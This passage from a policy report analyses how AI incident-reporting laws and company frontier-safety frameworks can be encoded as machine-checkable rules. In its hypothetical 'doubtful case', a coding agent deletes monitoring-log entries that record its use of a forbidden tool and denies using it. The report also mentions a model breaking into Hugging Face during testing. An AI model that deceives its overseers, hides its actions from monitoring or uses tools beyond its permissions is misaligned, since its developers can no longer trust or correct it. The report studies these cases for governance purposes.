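The table also lacks a column for legal force. This is a serious omission because the Canadian text was a bill that died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so it never bound anyone. A developer using PASTA could still see "violations" of it listed beside violations of the AI Act.

The user describes the system in a model card, a structured document with sections such as intended uses and training data. Participants in a user study took about 28 minutes to complete one. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then compares sections of the card with articles of the policies and gives each pair a violation score from 0 (full compliance) to 5 (critical violation). PASTA skips pairs that a model has already rated as irrelevant, such as the developer's contact details paired with an article about risk assessment, which reduces the cost by 44.9%. Checking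 all five policies takes less than two minutes and costs about $3.

Yang and colleagues compared PASTA's scores with those of human experts using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the pairs in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.63 for violations and 0.76 for relevance. The higher correlation for relevance makes sense because a model can often tell from the topic that an article on data quality is relevant to a section on training data, but to judge a violation it has to apply the article's conditions to the facts.

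Between 87% and 94% of PASTA's scores were within one point of the experts' scores. This is a loose measure of agreement, because on a six-point scale one point either way can cover half of the possible scores. If an expert gave a pair 2, for example, a PASTA score of 1, 2 or 3 would count as close. The figures support using PASTA to decide which articles to read first, but not using it to decide whether a system complies.

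A high violation score might mean that the system breaks a rule or that the user left something out of the card. If the irrelevance filter wrongly drops a pair, that pair gets no violation score, so the developer may never learn that the article matters.

PASTA evaluates an AI system against each policy without classifying how the policies' duties are related. It can show that the system has data quality problems under two laws, but a person still has to determine whether one improvement would satisfy both.

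### An automated crosswalk with fixed topics

In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of the Japan AI Safety Institute used language models to compare pairs of policy documents on 15 predefined topics, such as data quality, transparency and security. For each topic, a model summarises both documents, describes their differences and scores their similarity from 0 to 5. Because every pair is compared on the same topics, users can compare results across pairs.

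The researchers compared the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with nine other documents, including South Korea's AI framework law and the White House's 2025 action plan. They ran each comparison with five language models, using the same instructions. The results differed substantially between models. For example, scores for content authentication, which covers measures such as watermarks on AI-generated images, varied widely.

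In practice, the results would probably vary even more. Before the test, ChatGPT-5.2 had extracted the relevant activities from each document and assigned them to topics. All five models received the same extracts, so the test did not measure disagreement over which passages to include. Missing passages were a major problem in the work on Policy-to-Tests.

Three AI safety researchers also scored two of the document pairs. Their scores were close to one another, with standard deviations generally no more than one point, but the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average. A two-point error can turn "largely aligned" into "limited overlap". The researchers' agreement may be somewhat inflated, because they all saw the same machine-written summaries and comparisons before scoring.

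Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining the scores of several models, which would reduce errors that differ from model to model but not errors that the models share. Newer and larger models might match human scores more closely. Even a perfect similarity score would not show which of two documents is stricter, or whether either is binding. A score of 0 can mean that the documents differ or that one does not cover the topic, and the two cases have very different consequences for a developer. The researchers intended the crosswalk to help people inspect policies, and it suits that purpose better than compliance checking.

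### A shared manifest with separate thresholds

Regulators could also leave their rules separate and standardise the facts that developers report. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine-readable "risk manifest" that would accompany an AI system across borders. The manifest would report measures of bias, energy use and the origins of training data in a common format. Each jurisdiction could then apply its own legal thresholds to the same information.

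Suppose two laws limit bias in hiring software by comparing how often it selects people from different groups. State X requires the lowest selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest, and State Z requires at least 90%. If the manifest reports a ratio of 85%, the system passes in State X and fails in State Z. The developer measures the ratio only once, neither state has to change its law, and nobody has to write a common rule that uses the stricter threshold.

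The same approach could work for the computation thresholds in frontier AI laws. If a manifest records 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a checker can apply the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and California's threshold of 10²⁶ separately. A single figure is enough only if both laws count the same computation. If one included later fine-tuning and the other did not, the manifest would need two figures.

Wasi and colleagues point to the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program, as a precedent for AI manifests. It spread in the United States through an executive order and government purchasing requirements, without an international treaty, and they hope manifests will spread in a similar way. The comparison is strongest for the origins of training data, which a developer can list much like software components. It is weaker for bias, because a model's bias score depends on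 the test data and the chosen measure, and the model may behave differently on new kinds of input.

Choosing what to measure also involves policy. The proposal would require at least one overall measure of fairness and one that compares groups, but it gives developers some choice of which measures to use, so two developers could both produce valid manifests that a regulator cannot compare. If State X's law uses selection rates and a manifest reports only error rates, the checker has to return "undetermined".

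Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that large companies could shape standards in their own favour and that smaller ones might not be able to afford them. They call for cheap tools and open standards that can be revised over time. For frontier AI, the manifest would need to cover more than its three main subjects, since the state laws also concern catastrophic risk. It could usefully add the amount of computation used in training, the date of each release, and the version and publication date of the safety framework. These facts are easier to standardise than whether the developer's safeguards are "reasonable", which each jurisdiction could continue to decide for itself.

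## A worked example: reporting a serious AI incident

California, New York, Illinois and the EU all have rules requiring frontier AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These rules are a favourable test for a common form, because they are short, they give deadlines in hours or days, and the three states use the same definition of an incident.

### The duties and their versions

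A coder first has to find the right version of each text, which is hardest for New York. The RAISE bill that the legislature passed in 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report a "safety incident" to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, according to Willkie (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul proposed giving them 15 days and requiring reports only for incidents that had definitely occurred. Legislators secured the 72-hour deadline and a requirement that developers report incidents they reasonably believe have occurred, according to City & State New York (2025).

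Hochul signed the promised amendment on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced the original article. Reports now go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, so a checker that still used the 2025 bill would send them to the wrong authorities.

The EU has two duties to report serious AI incidents. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) explains that Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, while Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report to the AI Office. The code of practice is one way for these providers to fulfil Article 55(1)(c). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* turns the general standard, "without undue delay", into deadlines in days. The Commission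 notes that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, for the duty in the AI Act |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Frontier developers | Signatories whose models have systemic risk |
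| What counts | A "critical safety incident" | The same | The same | Serious incidents in four groups |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief that it did | Learning enough for a reasonable belief that it occurred | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
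| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same | The same | No separate duty |
| Exceptions | Developers may follow designated federal rules instead | The same; also academic research at New York universities, and a state research consortium | Developers may follow designated federal rules instead | Exceptional circumstances; some reporting relief for small firms |
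| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | The same | The same | The AI Act's confidentiality rules |

In all three states, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A smaller developer that misses a reporting deadline still breaches its duty, but only a "large" one, with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined under these laws for failing to report.

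### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois repeat the list. Two require that at least one person be killed or injured. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which broadly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which doesn't require any harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

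A coder should take these definitions from the statutes, not summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine lists fraud among the crimes that can make a risk catastrophic, but the statutes list the narrower "theft by false pretense". California's law also defines "critical safety incident" twice. The theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, counts under the whistleblower chapter even if it only damages property, but counts under the reporting chapter only if it leads to death or injury. A coder who used one atom for both definitions would encode reporting duties that do not exist.

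The EU code instead groups incidents by the type of harm. The first three groups are serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, and deaths. The fourth includes breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to health, property or the environment. Serious harm to one user's mental health caused by a chatbot can therefore be an incident under the code without being one in any of the three states.

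### The duties as rules

The table below uses the notation of defeasible deontic logic. An asterisk marks every atom that needs human judgement. A computer can work out the others from records or other rules. Each outcome, such as `CA_15d`, is true if the developer acts before the deadline.

| Rule | Formal version | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | `access, access_injury* → incident` | Someone accesses, changes or takes the weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury |
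| d2 | `catastrophe* → incident` | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm |
| d3 | `control_loss*, loss_injury* → incident` | Loss of control of the model causes death or injury |
| d4 | `deception*, outside_test*, raised_risk* → incident` | The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
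| ca1 | `frontier, incident, discovered* ⇒O CA_15d` | Report to California's office within 15 days of discovering the incident |
| ca2 | `frontier, incident, imminent* ⇒O alert*` | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering that the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| ny1 | `frontier, ny_link ⇒ ny_covered` | New York's law covers developers of models with a link to the state |
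| ny2 | `ny_research* ⇒ ¬ny_covered` | It does not cover the exempt research |
| ny3 | `ny_covered, determined ⇒O NY_72h_a` | Report to New York's office within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred |
| ny4 | `ny_covered, belief* ⇒O NY_72h_b` | Report there within 72 hours of learning enough for a reasonable belief that one occurred |
| ny5 | `ny_covered, incident, imminent* ⇒O alert*` | As ca2 |
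| il1 | `frontier, belief* ⇒O IL_agency_72h` | Report to the Illinois agency within 72 hours of learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| il2 | `frontier, belief* ⇒O IL_AG_72h` | Report to the Illinois Attorney General by the same deadline |
| il3 | `frontier, incident, imminent* ⇒O alert*` | As ca2 |
| eu1 | `signatory, infrastructure* ⇒O EU_2d` | Report to the AI Office within 2 days if the model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
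| eu2 | `signatory, cyber* ⇒O EU_5d` | Within 5 days if it led to a serious cybersecurity breach |
| eu3 | `signatory, death* ⇒O EU_10d` | Within 10 days if it led to a death |
| eu4 | `signatory, other_harm* ⇒O EU_15d` | Within 15 days if it led to harm in the last group |
| eu5 | `signatory, first_report, ¬resolved* ⇒O EU_update` | Send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved |
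| eu6 | `signatory, resolved* ⇒O EU_final` | Send a final report within 60 days of resolving it |
| eu7 | `exceptional* ⇒P ¬EU_2d` | The developer may miss the 2-day deadline in exceptional circumstances; the other three deadlines need the same rule |

The rankings are ny2 > ny1 and eu7 > eu1, and the other EU deadlines have matching rankings. Rules eu1 to eu4 also apply when the signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The table covers only reports to the AI Office. A report to a national authority would need its own rule, and a person would have to decide whether that authority is "applicable".

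The rules take 23 facts as input, and 17 of them need judgement. A computer can settle the other six (`access`, `frontier`, `ny_link`, `determined`, `signatory` and `first_report`), but even these depend on good records. For example, a thief with a stolen password looks like an authorised user in an access log, and a developer can keep `determined` false by never recording a conclusion.

A program can easily compare a report's date with its deadline once it knows when the time limit began. For most of these duties, that start time comes from an atom with an asterisk, such as `discovered` or `belief`, so a person has to supply a date and time as well as a yes-or-no answer.

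### Choices that the coder has to make

Rules ny4, il1 and il2 leave out the condition `incident`. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly both require developers to report "any critical safety incident", but the clock can start when the developer only has reason to believe one has occurred. If the coder added `incident`, a developer whose reasonable belief turned out to be wrong would never have had a duty to report. The coder could store this possible reading as an alternative, but it would not help a developer decide whether to report, because the 72 hours may end before anyone knows whether the belief was right.

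The "or" between New York's two starting points is also ambiguous. Suppose the facts support a reasonable belief on Monday, and the developer makes its determination on Friday. Rules ny3 and ny4 create separate duties, so a report is due on Thursday. A developer might argue that "or" allows it to wait until 72 hours after its determination. But then it could delay the report by delaying the determination, and the reasonable-belief clause would have little effect.

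In California and New York, the ordinary duty to report is "subject to" the 24-hour duty, while the Illinois text omits these words. They could mean that the urgent alert replaces the later report. A coder who read them this way would add:

```
ca3: frontier, incident, imminent*  ⇒P  ¬CA_15d

ca3 > ca1
```

This reading is unlikely because the alert may go only to the police, and the state office might then never receive a report on the most dangerous incidents. The main table therefore requires both.

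The EU code can produce a deadline that has already passed. Suppose a signatory learns on March 1 that a power company was using its model during a blackout, and first suspects on March 6 that the model caused irreversible damage to the grid. The suspicion triggers eu1, but the two-day deadline runs from when the signatory learned of the model's involvement, so it passed on March 3. A person has to decide whether the exception for exceptional circumstances excuses the delay.

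### A clear case

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, earns $2 billion a year, offers the model in New York and the EU, and has signed the code. A thief copies the weights and uses the model to break into a Belgian hospital's network and change a patient's drug dose. The patient dies. The hospital restores its systems the same day, but the thief still controls drug pumps at another hospital. The developer's investigators learn and confirm all this at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, and immediately record that a critical safety incident has occurred.

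Rule d1 makes this an incident in all three states. Every clock starts at the same time, so the program can list the deadlines:

| Deadline | Duty | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m., March 2 (24 hours) | Tell an appropriate authority about the danger at the other hospital | ca2, ny5, il3 |
| 9 a.m., March 4 (72 hours) | Report to New York's office, the Illinois agency and the Illinois Attorney General | ny3, ny4, il1, il2 |
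| March 6 (5 days) | Report the cybersecurity breach to the AI Office | eu2 |
| March 11 (10 days) | Report the death to the AI Office | eu3 |
| March 16 (15 days) | Report to California's office | ca1 |

One alert could satisfy all three states because they use the same wording, but a person has to choose an appropriate authority, probably the Belgian police. One report to the AI Office by March 6 could cover both the breach and the death. If the developer files it that day and the incident is still unresolved, the next update is due by April 3.

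The developer has to report this death in Belgium to three American states because their definitions do not depend on where the harm occurs. If the investigators had confirmed the same facts on December 1, 2026, the New York and Illinois duties would not yet have applied, but the developer would still have had to send the urgent alert under California's law and report to California and the AI Office.

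### A doubtful case

The same developer uses its model as an internal coding agent. At 9 a.m. on March 1, an engineer notices that the agent has deleted entries from a monitoring log during ordinary work. At 9 a.m. on March 5, investigators find that the deleted entries recorded the agent's use of a forbidden tool, and that the agent had denied using it. Nobody is hurt. At 9 a.m. on March 15, a safety committee concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

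Only d4 could apply. The agent was not in a test, and the investigators have good evidence of deception. The difficult atom is `raised_risk`, because people could reasonably disagree about whether hiding the use of one tool shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer must also decide when it knew enough to start each clock:

| When the developer knew enough | New York and Illinois | California |
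|---|---|---|
| March 1, when the engineer saw the log | 9 a.m., March 4 | March 16 |
| March 5, when the investigators reported | 9 a.m., March 8 | March 20 |
| March 15, when the committee decided | 9 a.m., March 18 | March 30 |

The reporting periods can start on different days. If the facts supported a reasonable belief on March 5 but the developer "discovered" the incident only through the committee's decision, its reports would be due on March 8 in New York and Illinois and on March 30 in California.

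The committee might instead have decided that the deception did not raise catastrophic risk enough. If the committee was right, the developer would have had no duty in California, because ca1 requires an actual incident. New York and Illinois could still argue under ny4, il1 and il2 that the facts had supported a reasonable belief on March 5. Under the alternative reading, which adds `incident` to those rules, the developer would have had no duty in those states either.

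The EU code may not require a report, because nobody was hurt and no infrastructure failed. That depends on whether deleting a log counts as a "serious cybersecurity breach". The code lists cyberattacks and the theft of weights as examples, but such lists are not exhaustive, according to its glossary. If the deletion qualifies and the engineer knew on March 1 that the agent was responsible, the report is due by March 6.

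The checker returns "undetermined" because the result depends on atoms that nobody has decided yet. But the deadlines may pass while the developer looks for an answer, so the checker should also show the earliest possible deadline, here 9 a.m. on March 4, and name the atoms that a person needs to decide before then.

The developer could report early as a precaution. All three states allow it to amend its report later, and signatories of the EU code recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The states' public-records exemptions cover reports "of a critical safety incident", but the three laws do not address whether an exemption protects a report about an event that turns out not to be such an incident. State authorities can also pass reports on to other parts of government.

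### The strictest common rule

A developer that wanted one procedure for all four instruments could combine their strictest parts:

| Part | Strictest choice | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers and signatories of the code | All four |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents and the code's serious incidents | All four |
| What starts the clock | The earliest starting point in any instrument | New York, Illinois or the EU |
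| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, otherwise 72 hours | EU, New York and Illinois |
| Recipients | All five named bodies | All four |
| Urgent danger | An alert within 24 hours | The three states |
| Later reports | An update every four weeks and a final report | EU |

In the rules, `suspected*` means that the developer has reason to believe or suspect that an event under either definition has occurred. `all_72h` means that all five bodies receive a report within 72 hours:

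```
m1: frontier                                 →   covered
m2: signatory                                →   covered
m3: covered, imminent*                       ⇒O  alert*
m4: covered, suspected*, infrastructure*     ⇒O  all_2d
m5: covered, suspected*                      ⇒O  all_72h
m6: covered, first_report, ¬resolved*        ⇒O  all_update
m7: covered, resolved*                       ⇒O  all_final
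```

If each report also contains everything that any recipient requires, a developer that follows these rules will meet the reporting deadlines in all four instruments. But the rules misstate what each instrument requires:

| Subject | Merged rule | Actual duty |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to one user's mental health | Report to all five bodies | Only the EU code covers this harm by itself, with a 15-day deadline |
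| Deception that harms nobody | Report to all five bodies | Only the states require a report, unless it is also a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Knowledge | Suspicion starts California's clock | Discovery starts it |
| California's deadline | 2 days or 72 hours | 15 days |
| Recipients | Every incident goes to all five bodies | Each instrument has its own recipients |
| A signatory whose largest model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Report to the three states too | Report only under the EU code |
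| Exempt research in New York | Report | New York requires no report |
| Later reports | Send updates and a final report to everyone | Only the EU code requires them; the states permit amended reports |
| Legal force | Every deadline looks equally binding | The states' deadlines are law, while the code's are voluntary commitments |

For the deleted log, the merged rule would require a report to the AI Office even if the code did not. Extra reports can also expose information. If the developer reported a user's mental health crisis to California, the report might fall outside the public-records exemption, because the event was not a critical safety incident.

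Some parts can be merged with less loss. The coder can store d1 to d4 once, with links to all three state laws, as long as the definitions stay the same. The atom `frontier` may need separate versions sooner. From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier developer, and the other states don't have to adopt California's changes.

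The reports also overlap in content. The EU code lists seven items for the first report, including the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The states' reporting forms add only two items, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. A nine-field record could therefore supply the content for all the first reports, with separate rules to determine who receives one and when.

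The three states also let developers combine their reporting duties. If a state designates a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own, a developer can declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. Following that rule then satisfies the state's reporting duty, and breaking it violates the state's law. New York would still require copies of the federal reports. Illinois can accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits, so a rule without them could replace the reporting duties in California and New York but not in Illinois. A checker could apply this option using records of the state's designation and the developer's declaration.

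## Which frontier-AI clauses can be made checkable

Even the incident-reporting rules, with their deadlines in hours and days, depend mostly on facts that a person has to judge. Other frontier AI clauses range from those that can be checked against a number in a computer log to those that no event could contradict. Companies' safety frameworks contain the whole range. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is in version 3.1. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's own approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties.

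| Group | Source | Clause | What a program can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable from records | SB 53 | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | Whether the logged operations exceed the number |
| Computable from records | Anthropic | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | The time between two reports |
| Checkable after a judgement | OpenAI | If risks "exceed acceptable risk levels, the model is not deployed" | Whether OpenAI deployed a model after someone judged its risks too high |
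| Procedural | Google DeepMind | The risk assessment "will be supplemented with a safety case" | Whether a safety case exists, but not whether its argument is sound |
| No testable content | Anthropic | "We broadly expect to lead the industry" | Nothing |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

Small differences in wording can move a clause from one group to another. OpenAI's clause above depends on the risk itself, so an outsider could argue that the company misjudged it. Google DeepMind instead allows external deployment "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". A program can check meeting minutes for that decision, but even a badly mistaken decision would satisfy the clause.

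Many clauses in the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems need judgement. Buscemi and colleagues note that "appropriate accuracy" and "sufficient robustness" have to be interpreted for each use. For procedural duties, a human reviewer may check no more than a program would. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review about once a year, but it will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time without checking whether its risk estimate was right.

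Google DeepMind says it "may also consider disclosing information" to outside organisations, which is true whether or not it discloses anything. Its governance section mentions a "comprehensive internal governance structure" but names no body or deadline. The Substack review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin.

### What counts towards a compute threshold

Before a program can check a compute threshold, someone has to decide which operations to add up. The program then only has to compare two numbers, which makes the threshold seem like the easiest clause to encode.

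| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Effect of crossing it | The Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, but the provider can argue that it poses no systemic risk | The company counts as a frontier developer | The same, for models with a link to New York |
| Revenue test | None | Above $500 million a year for "large" developers | The same |

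California's definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Recital 111 of the AI Act covers work meant to improve the model before deployment, and it lists the generation of synthetic data as an example. Suppose a developer's log contains these entries:

| Work | Operations | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | Counts | Counts |
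| Generating synthetic training data | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning before release | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning six months after release | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Counts | Not mentioned |

The model passes the EU threshold about an eighth of the way through the original run. Under California's statute, its total on the day of release is 9 × 10²⁵ without the synthetic data and 10.5 × 10²⁵ with it. The model therefore crosses California's threshold before release if the coder counts the synthetic data, and only after the later fine-tuning if not. The statute's list begins with "shall include", so it may also cover work that it does not name.

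The log may not be enough either, because California's definition of a frontier developer also covers a company that has started training and "intends to use" enough computation. The program therefore needs the company's plans as an input. If another company fine-tunes the finished model, somebody has to decide whose operations count. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, that company generally counts as a provider in its own right only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The revenue test also includes the income of affiliates, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company can count as large.

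### From a capability to a safeguard

Company frameworks consist largely of conditional promises: if a model reaches a certain capability, the company will apply certain safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The promises can be written as follows:

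```
h1: high*                     ⇒O   security*
h2: high*, external_release   ⇒O   misuse_safeguards*
h3: high*, large_internal*    ⇒O   misalignment_safeguards*
k1: critical*                 ⇒O   halt*
k2: critical*, specified*     ⇒P  ¬halt*

k2 > k1
```

At the High level, OpenAI must secure the model, protect it against misuse before releasing it, and protect against misalignment before using it internally on a large scale. At the Critical level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Eight of the nine atoms have an asterisk because they need a judgement, and OpenAI makes those judgements itself. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

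Rule k1 became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI was testing a model called Astra. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it believed that the model met the threshold. The start of the duty to halt depends on what `critical*` means:

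| Meaning of `critical*` | Duty starts |
|---|---|
| Astra has the capability | On an unknown date |
| OpenAI cannot rule it out | August 6 |
| OpenAI has concluded that Astra has it | By September 1 |

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. A program could confirm both actions from the logs, but a person would still have to decide whether "further development" meant only those runs or all work on the model.

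It is also unclear when the duty ends. Read literally, k2 lets development resume once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, even if it hasn't installed them. Elsewhere the framework requires safeguards during development, so a coder would need to add that requirement as another rule.

A promise that depends on a model's capability may not apply when people need it most if the company underestimates the model. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, whom Constantin cites, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A checker applying a capability-based monitoring rule to the same estimate would have found no duty to monitor. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on a model at least as capable as one called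 Sol.

All three companies also have a threshold for AI that automates AI research, but the thresholds and their consequences differ:

| Company | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Security research, central logs of AI development, alignment assessments and externally reviewed reports |
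| OpenAI | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | A safety case before deployment, and a recommended security level for the whole field to adopt |

If automation tripled the speed of progress, it could cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's speed criterion. A crosswalk that labelled all three "automated AI research" would hide both this difference and the fact that only OpenAI promises to halt.

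### Promises that depend on the company's view or its rivals

A company can sometimes relax a safeguard without changing the text of its policy. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, but its policy also lets a model pass the security test if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". In a rule set, this would be a permission that overrides the recommended level and depends only on the company's own assessment, so missing the recommended level would never be a breach by itself. Google DeepMind may also lower the level if similar public models have weaker security.

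In April 2025, OpenAI said it may "adjust" its requirements if another laboratory releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

Anthropic's first policy made a simpler promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current version promises delays in two situations. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety,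 it will delay until it matches their precautions.

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument against an unconditional pause. But the new conditions for a pause depend on competitors' unreleased models and safety measures, and Anthropic accepts that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions are met. A checker would therefore often have to return "undetermined".

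### When the developer can rewrite the rule

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that its latest evaluations had finished three days after the three-month limit (Anthropic, 2026). The new version extended the limit to six months. A program would report a three-day breach under the old version, but the same evaluations would have been almost three months early under the new one.

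The change may have been sensible, since Anthropic said the extra days had improved the evaluations and a longer interval would avoid rushed work. But a checker that stored only the current text would miss the breach of the earlier version. If it keeps dated versions, as it must for the AI Act's postponed duties, it can run the same facts through both the old version and the new one. Any difference in the verdicts shows where the company relaxed or tightened its rule. This comparison would be needed regularly, because Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

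Some changes are hard to find by comparing clauses. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether the rate of AI progress has doubled. If systems normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve about 81-fold to meet the test, which is two years of progress in one. In July, Anthropic revised the threshold to make clear that keeping progress at ninefold with AI tools does not cross it, even if progress would have slowed to threefold without them, because the overall rate has not risen.

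The threshold also defines a "highly capable" model. The promises about delays apply only to models with that status, as does the compulsory outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions. Editing the definition can therefore stop several duties from applying without changing their wording. A coder would notice this by running test cases through the old and new versions.

If a company can amend a promise at any time, it is only bound to keep the promise or change it first. How useful that is to outsiders depends on when they learn of a change. Anthropic's board must approve changes, and the company promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. After a material update to its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI allows itself 30 days to publish the changes and the reasons for them. If it changed a rule on May 1 and released a model under the new rule on May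 5, an outside checker might wrongly report a breach on May 10, because the new text might not appear until May 31. The checker should therefore treat any apparent breach from the previous 30 days as provisional.

OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. For such a procedural duty, a program could compare the dates of the document and the run, but an expert would have to assess the document's argument.

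### How state law gives a framework legal force

Under SB 53, a large developer must write a safety framework, publish it, implement it and comply with it. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. Two rules capture the main idea:

```
s1: large                                   ⇒O  publish_framework
s2: large, framework_requires(X) on date D  ⇒O  X on date D
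```

Under rule s2, a developer that changes its framework also changes its legal duties. SB 53 limits this power only lightly, by requiring the developer to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

A vague promise creates only a vague duty, and a statement such as "we expect to lead the industry" contains nothing enforceable under s2. Such a statement may still matter because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer implements its framework. A company that described a governance structure it did not have could violate that ban, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

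The coder also has to find the right document. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California law. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The highest cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, but has no instruction to halt development. OpenAI says there only that it will not deploy a model with unacceptable risks unless it adds sufficient safeguards. Rule k1 therefore seems to remain a voluntary promise. The Attorney General could argue otherwise, since OpenAI also writes in the Frontier Governance Framework that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices".

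The two documents also define severe harm differently. The legal document covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An incident that could kill 200 people would count only under the legal document. Anthropic likewise uses separate compliance documents for statutory definitions, so a checker that treated its Responsible Scaling Policy as its Californian framework could test the wrong promises.

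SB 53 may also encourage vague drafting, because a developer can be fined more easily for breaking a precise promise than for misusing its "holistic judgment". Companies' use of separate legal documents fits this explanation but does not prove it, since they also need those documents to match statutory terms. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements the law. A stricter standard for detail would give automated checkers more clauses to test.

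### California's voluntary audits

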